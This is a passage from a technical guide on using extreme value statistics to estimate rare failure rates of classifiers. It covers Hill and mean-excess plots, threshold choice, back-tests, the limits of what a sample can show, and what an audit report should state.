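Suppose an auditor simulates 10,000 values from each of three distributions: a standard Gaussian, a log-normal (the exponential of a standard Gaussian) and a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Their true shape parameters ξ are 0, 0 and 1/3. The table gives exact results, without sampling noise, at the levels that 5%, 1% and 0.1% of values exceed, or k = 500, 100 and 10. The "matching ξ" is the shape of the generalized Pareto distribution that fits the tail just above each level.

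| Quantity | Level | Gaussian | Log-normal | Student t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean excess | top 5% | 0.42 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Mean excess | top 1% | 0.34 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Mean excess | top 0.1% | 0.28 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Hill estimate of ξ | top 5% | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Hill estimate of ξ | top 1% | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Hill estimate of ξ | top 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Matching ξ | top 5% | −0.20 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
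| Matching ξ | top 1% | −0.13 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Matching ξ | top 0.1% | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

### Quantile plots

A quantile plot compares the sorted data with the quantiles of the assumed distribution. It plots the i-th smallest of n observations against the quantile at i/(n + 1). If the assumption holds, the points lie close to a straight line. If the upper tail is heavier than assumed, the last points bend upwards.

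The last points on the plot matter most to an auditor, but they are also the noisiest. The largest of 400 standard Gaussian values lies between 2.4 and 3.7 in 90% of samples. For a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1, the largest value is typically about 4.9, but in about a fifth of samples it falls inside the Gaussian range. The plot therefore needs uncertainty bands. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) describes how to make them by simulating many samples from the fitted distribution, refitting it to each one, and seeing how much the points vary.

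### Mean-excess plots

A mean-excess plot shows, for each level u, the average amount by which values above u exceed it. For a generalized Pareto tail with ξ below 1, the plot is a straight line with slope b = ξ/(1 − ξ), so ξ = b/(1 + b). According to *Consistency bands for the mean excess function* (2015), a rising line indicates a heavy tail, a flat line an exponential one and a falling line a light one.

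The log-normal is an exception to this rule if "heavy" means a power law. Its mean excess rises from 3.4 to 5.0 as the level increases from 5.2 to 10.2, a slope of 0.32, which implies ξ = 0.24. Ghosh and Resnick (2009), in *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots*, found the same with 100,000 simulated log-normal values. Their estimate of ξ fell from 0.25 to 0.21 as they restricted the plot to higher levels, and they found the curvature hard to see even though they knew the true distribution.

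The right-hand end of the plot averages only a few values, so the analyst has to drop it, and the left-hand end belongs to the body of the data. This means two discretionary cuts, one more than other methods need. *Detecting tail behavior* (2015) adds confidence bounds to the plot, but "close to linear" remains a matter of judgement, as Ghosh and Resnick (2010) concede in *When does the mean excess plot look linear?*

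The method also fails if ξ is 1 or more, because the true mean excess is then infinite while the sample average is always finite. No positive slope can give an estimate of ξ above 1. For simulated data with ξ = 2, Ghosh and Resnick's fitted line had a slope of about 7,800, which gives an estimate of 0.9999. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) proposes an alternative that works without a finite mean.

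### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator assumes a power-law tail. It takes the k largest values, divides each by the next largest value u, and averages the logarithms of the ratios:

H = average of log(x/u) over the k largest values x.

An analyst plots H against k and looks for a plateau. If the tail is a power law, H has a standard error of about ξ/√k.

Because every ratio is above 1, H is always positive, so it can't be used to detect a light tail. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) illustrates this with log-normal samples. In the table, H at k = 500 is 0.42 for the log-normal and 0.41 for the t distribution, with a standard error of about 0.02. At k = 10 the values differ by 0.06, but the standard error is about 0.1. A Hill plot of 10,000 values therefore can't reliably separate the two, although ξ is 0 for the log-normal and 1/3 for the t distribution.

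Adding a constant to all the data also changes H. For a pure power law with ξ = 1/3 and a minimum of 1, adding 10 to every value reduces H for the top 1% from 0.33 to 0.13. Classifier scores often have an arbitrary zero, so the auditor should check whether moving it alters the conclusion.

The error can also make a tail look too light. *Levy-stable distributions revisited* simulated distributions with a tail exponent just below 2 and therefore infinite variance. The Hill method greatly overestimated the exponent, so such data can appear to have finite variance.

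### Stability as k changes

If a generalized Pareto distribution with shape ξ and scale σ holds above u, it also holds above any higher level v, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). An auditor can therefore refit the tail for many values of k and plot the estimates of ξ. The estimates should stay level once k is small enough, and a steady drift suggests that the limiting form does not yet apply.

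Fits for neighbouring values of k share most of their data, so a smooth stretch of the plot may reflect only this overlap. The intervals are also wide. A maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ near 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.06 at k = 500 and 0.4 at k = 10, so sampling error would hide the log-normal's drift from 0.28 to 0.21. Belzile and Davison tested an automatic version of the method, which takes the lowest level whose interval covers all the estimates at higher levels, and found that it usually chose very low levels.

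They also applied most of the selection methods they reviewed to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua. Methods that fit a generalized Pareto distribution gave values of ξ from 0.07 to 0.24 but fairly similar estimates of the 100-year rainfall, from 108 to 125 mm. Most of the other methods used the Hill estimator, and their estimates of it ranged from 48 to 348 mm. An auditor should therefore plot both ξ and the quantity that matters, such as the cut-off for the target rate, against k.

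### Why the log-normal converges so slowly

A power law with exponent a is a straight line with slope −a when both axes are logarithmic. The log-normal tail curves very gently on such a plot. Its local exponent is 2.1 at the top 5%, 2.7 at the top 1%, 3.4 at the top 0.1% and 4.9 at one in a million. Over the range that a typical sample covers, the tail looks much like a power law.

The matching ξ is approximately 1/z − 1/z² for large z, where z is the logarithm of the level. This ξ falls as z rises, but z is also a Gaussian quantile, so it grows very slowly as events become rarer. The quantile is 4.8 at a probability of one in a million and only 6.0 at one in a billion, where the matching ξ is still 0.14. Bringing ξ down to 0.05 would require events with a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹.

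The Gaussian's ξ also approaches zero, but from below and faster. Belzile and Davison fitted generalized Pareto distributions to ten million Gaussian values above each of three levels and still obtained negative estimates of ξ: −0.123 for the top 10%, −0.117 for the top 5% and −0.088 for the top 1%. These estimates are closer to zero than the matching values in the table because maximum likelihood uses all the exceedances. The fitted quantiles were accurate for tail probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴.

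For a moderate extrapolation, the true limit of ξ can therefore be a worse choice than the value that fits the data. Suppose an auditor extrapolates from the top 5% of log-normal values to estimate the level that one value in 10,000 exceeds, which is 41. An exponential tail (ξ = 0, the true limit) with the correct mean excess gives 26, which 5.5 values in 10,000 exceed. The value that fits the data, ξ = 0.28, gives 48, which 0.56 in 10,000 exceed. At a target of one in a million, values exceed the exponential estimate 95 times as often as intended, and exceed the estimate from ξ = 0.28 only one-eleventh as often as intended. Gruffaz and colleagues exclude positive ξ from their method, so it would be prone to setting the level too low.

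### Goodness-of-fit tests

A goodness-of-fit test measures the gap between the observed exceedances and the fitted generalized Pareto distribution. The Cramér–von Mises statistic averages the squared gap in cumulative probability, and the Anderson–Darling statistic gives more weight to the tails. A small p-value is evidence against the fit. As with CLEVER's maxima, the test rejects poor fits too rarely unless it accounts for σ and ξ having been estimated from the same data.

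Bader, Yan and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, run such tests at a series of levels and choose the lowest one above which the fit is adequate. They use stopping rules intended to limit false rejections across the series. Belzile and Davison object that the theory behind those rules requires independent p-values, whereas each test includes all the exceedances used in the next. The distortion seems to be small in simulations.

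Passing a goodness-of-fit test is weak evidence that the tail assumption holds. A test on few exceedances will seldom reject even a poor fit, and a test on more may still accept a distribution that describes the data well but has the wrong limit. For example, the matching fit to the log-normal's top 5% puts the top 1% above 10.3, close to the true level of 10.2, so a test on 500 exceedances has almost no chance of detecting that ξ eventually falls to zero. The usual tests also assume continuous data, so an auditor should test unrounded scores, preferably log odds rather than probabilities that all appear as 1.00.

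### A back-test

A back-test checks the extrapolation itself, on data that played no part in the fit:

1. Divide the cases at random into two parts.
2. Fit the tail to the k most extreme cases in the first part.
3. Use the fit to predict a level that a much smaller share p of cases should exceed.
4. Count how many cases in the second part exceed it, and compare the count with the expected number.

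Suppose each part contains 10,000 values from the t distribution above, and the auditor predicts the level for p = 1 in 1,000. If the prediction is correct, the expected count of values above that level is 10, and the count will be between 4 and 17 at least 95% of the time. A Gaussian with the correct mean and variance puts the level so low that about 64 values exceed it, so it clearly fails the check.

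Now suppose a generalized Pareto fit to the top 5% gives the matching ξ of 0.21. The fit predicts a 1-in-1,000 level of 9.1, which about 14 values exceed on average, so it would pass the back-test roughly five times out of six. But if the auditor then uses the fit to predict the one-in-a-million level, the true rate of values above that level is nine in a million. The back-test supports the fit at 1 in 1,000 but gives no direct evidence about rarer events.

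An auditor can also use this idea to choose k. Belzile and Davison review a Bayesian method that scores each candidate k by how well the resulting fit predicts the data above a single higher validation level. The method's choice of k varied a lot from sample to sample, but its estimates of the 1-in-1,000 level were reasonably good. No method was best for every distribution they simulated.

A random split can hide a recent change that has affected new inputs but few of the stored ones, because both parts will look alike. Fitting on earlier cases and testing on later ones can reveal such a change.

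### What no sample can show

Suppose a classifier always fails on a small group of inputs, such as scans from one faulty machine, and never fails otherwise. The group makes up a share q of all inputs, and the auditor draws n inputs independently.

1. Each draw misses the group with probability 1 − q, so all n miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For large n this is about 37% if q = 1/n and 5% if q = 3/n.
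2. Compare this population with a clean one that has no such group but is otherwise identical. A sample that misses the group has exactly the same distribution as a sample from the clean population.
3. Any plot, test or fitted model therefore gives the same results, equally often, in both cases.
4. Suppose a procedure certifies that the failure rate is below q in a share a of clean samples. When the group exists, the rate is q and the certificate is false, but the procedure still issues it with probability at least a(1 − q)ⁿ.

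If q = 1/n and the procedure always certifies clean samples, it is wrong at least 37% of the time when the group exists. To keep false certificates below 5%, it could certify no more than 14% of clean samples. At q = 3/n, it can certify nearly all of them. This matches the minimum sample size for a distribution-free threshold.

A larger sample lowers the plausible size of a hidden group but does not rule one out. After a million inputs without a failure, a group that makes up one in a million inputs is still quite possible, and a system that handles 100 million inputs a year would receive about 100 inputs from it.

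Every claim about failures rarer than any observed depends on an assumption. Engelke and colleagues make the same point about any guarantee for a region without data. Extreme value theory requires a weaker assumption than a Gaussian model, but it still assumes that the tail continues smoothly beyond the largest observation.

The limit theorem alone does not guarantee this. For example, a mixture of a standard Gaussian and a one-in-a-million group centred on 1,000 satisfies the theorem's condition, with ξ = 0, because far enough out its tail is that of the rare group. But a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain only values from the standard Gaussian, and no fit to that sample would predict values near 1,000. The auditor needs the approximation to hold already at the level u where the fit begins. Clémençon and Sabourin acknowledge that error bounds for learning from extremes often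 leave out the bias from working at a finite level.

### Dependent cases and wrong labels

All the standard errors above assume independent observations. If 10,000 scans come from 2,000 patients, a group of patients with frequency 1 in 2,000 has a 37% chance of being absent, however many scans each patient contributed. Extremes also tend to cluster. If 100 exceedances come in clusters of five, they amount to about 20 independent events, and the standard error of ξ is roughly 2.2 (√5) times as large. One remedy is to keep only the largest value in each cluster. In a back-test, the auditor should put all of a patient's scans in the same part of the data. Belzile and Davison found that dependence had little effect on the level the selection methods chose, but that ignoring it caused large bias in estimates of return levels.

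Wrong labels do the most damage in the tail of a rare class. In an audit with 400 cancers and 53,000 healthy women, mislabelling one healthy woman in 10,000 as a cancer case would add about five false cancers. Their scores would probably look healthy, so they could make up a quarter of the 20 most extreme cases labelled cancer and distort the fitted tail. Experts can recheck those 20 cases quickly. They should also recheck a sample of cases labelled healthy, because rechecking only the apparent misses would remove false cancers without finding real cancers mislabelled as healthy.

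### Mixtures, shifts and adversaries

A group in the data can be too small to influence the fit. Suppose 99% of values are standard Gaussian and 1% come from a group with the same mean and five times the standard deviation. The smaller group accounts for 13% of values above 2, 67% of those above 3 and 98.5% of those above 4. A tail fitted mainly to values around 2 therefore describes the larger group, even though most of the extreme values come from the smaller one. The auditor should check how the mix of known groups changes among the extremes and fit each group separately where there are enough data.

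Fitting a mixture is not a reliable way to check for a heavy tail, because maximum likelihood can estimate a positive share for the heavy-tailed component even when the data are purely Gaussian. *Non-standard boundary behaviour in binary mixture models* (Battey, McCullagh and Xiang, 2024) gives a large-sample formula for the probability of this error when the model mixes a Gaussian with a fully specified heavy-tailed distribution. For a tail exponent of 3 and n observations, the probability is 1.5/log n, which is 16% for 10,000 observations and 11% for a million.

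A modest shift in the inputs after an audit can make an accurate fit badly wrong, and a light tail can be more fragile than a heavy one. Suppose one value in 10,000 exceeds a cut-off, and the whole distribution then shifts towards it by half a standard deviation. The rate of exceedance rises 6.4-fold for a Gaussian, but only about 13% for a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, because its cut-off is much farther from the centre. Seasonal or other known changes need separate fits, or a level u that varies with them.

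An adversary who finds the faulty group can send only inputs from it, which raises the group's share of inputs from 1/n to 1. A failure rate for ordinary use then no longer limits the damage, so the auditor has to search for the worst inputs directly.

### What an audit report should state

An audit report that includes an extrapolated failure rate should give enough detail for a reader to repeat the calculation and see where the evidence ends.

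- **The assumption.** The report should name the distribution and the quantity it describes, such as the log odds of confirmed cancers. It should also say which population the cases represent, and whether they are independent.
- **The tail sample size.** The report should give k, the rule for choosing it, and the estimated cut-off or failure rate for several other values of k. If the auditor chose k after seeing the results, the usual interval is too narrow.
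- **The interval.** It should cover the extrapolated quantity, not just ξ. For a power-law tail, a formula in *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) implies that an extrapolated cut-off has a relative standard error of about (ξ/√k) × √(1 + [log(k/(np))]²). With n = 10,000, k = 100 and ξ = 1/3, this is 8% for a target of 1 in 1,000 and 23% for 1 in 100,000. At the stricter target, the cut-off could be 46% too high or too low, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from a third of the target to six times the target. This interval covers sampling error only and assumes that the power law is correct.
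- **The back-test.** The report should give the predicted level, the expected and observed numbers of exceedances, and the way the auditor split the data.
- **The limit of the data.** The report should give the ceiling that counting alone supports (about 3/n at 95% confidence if n independent cases include no failures) and mark every lower figure as an extrapolation. It should also say whether the ceiling applies to ordinary inputs only or also to inputs that an adversary chooses.
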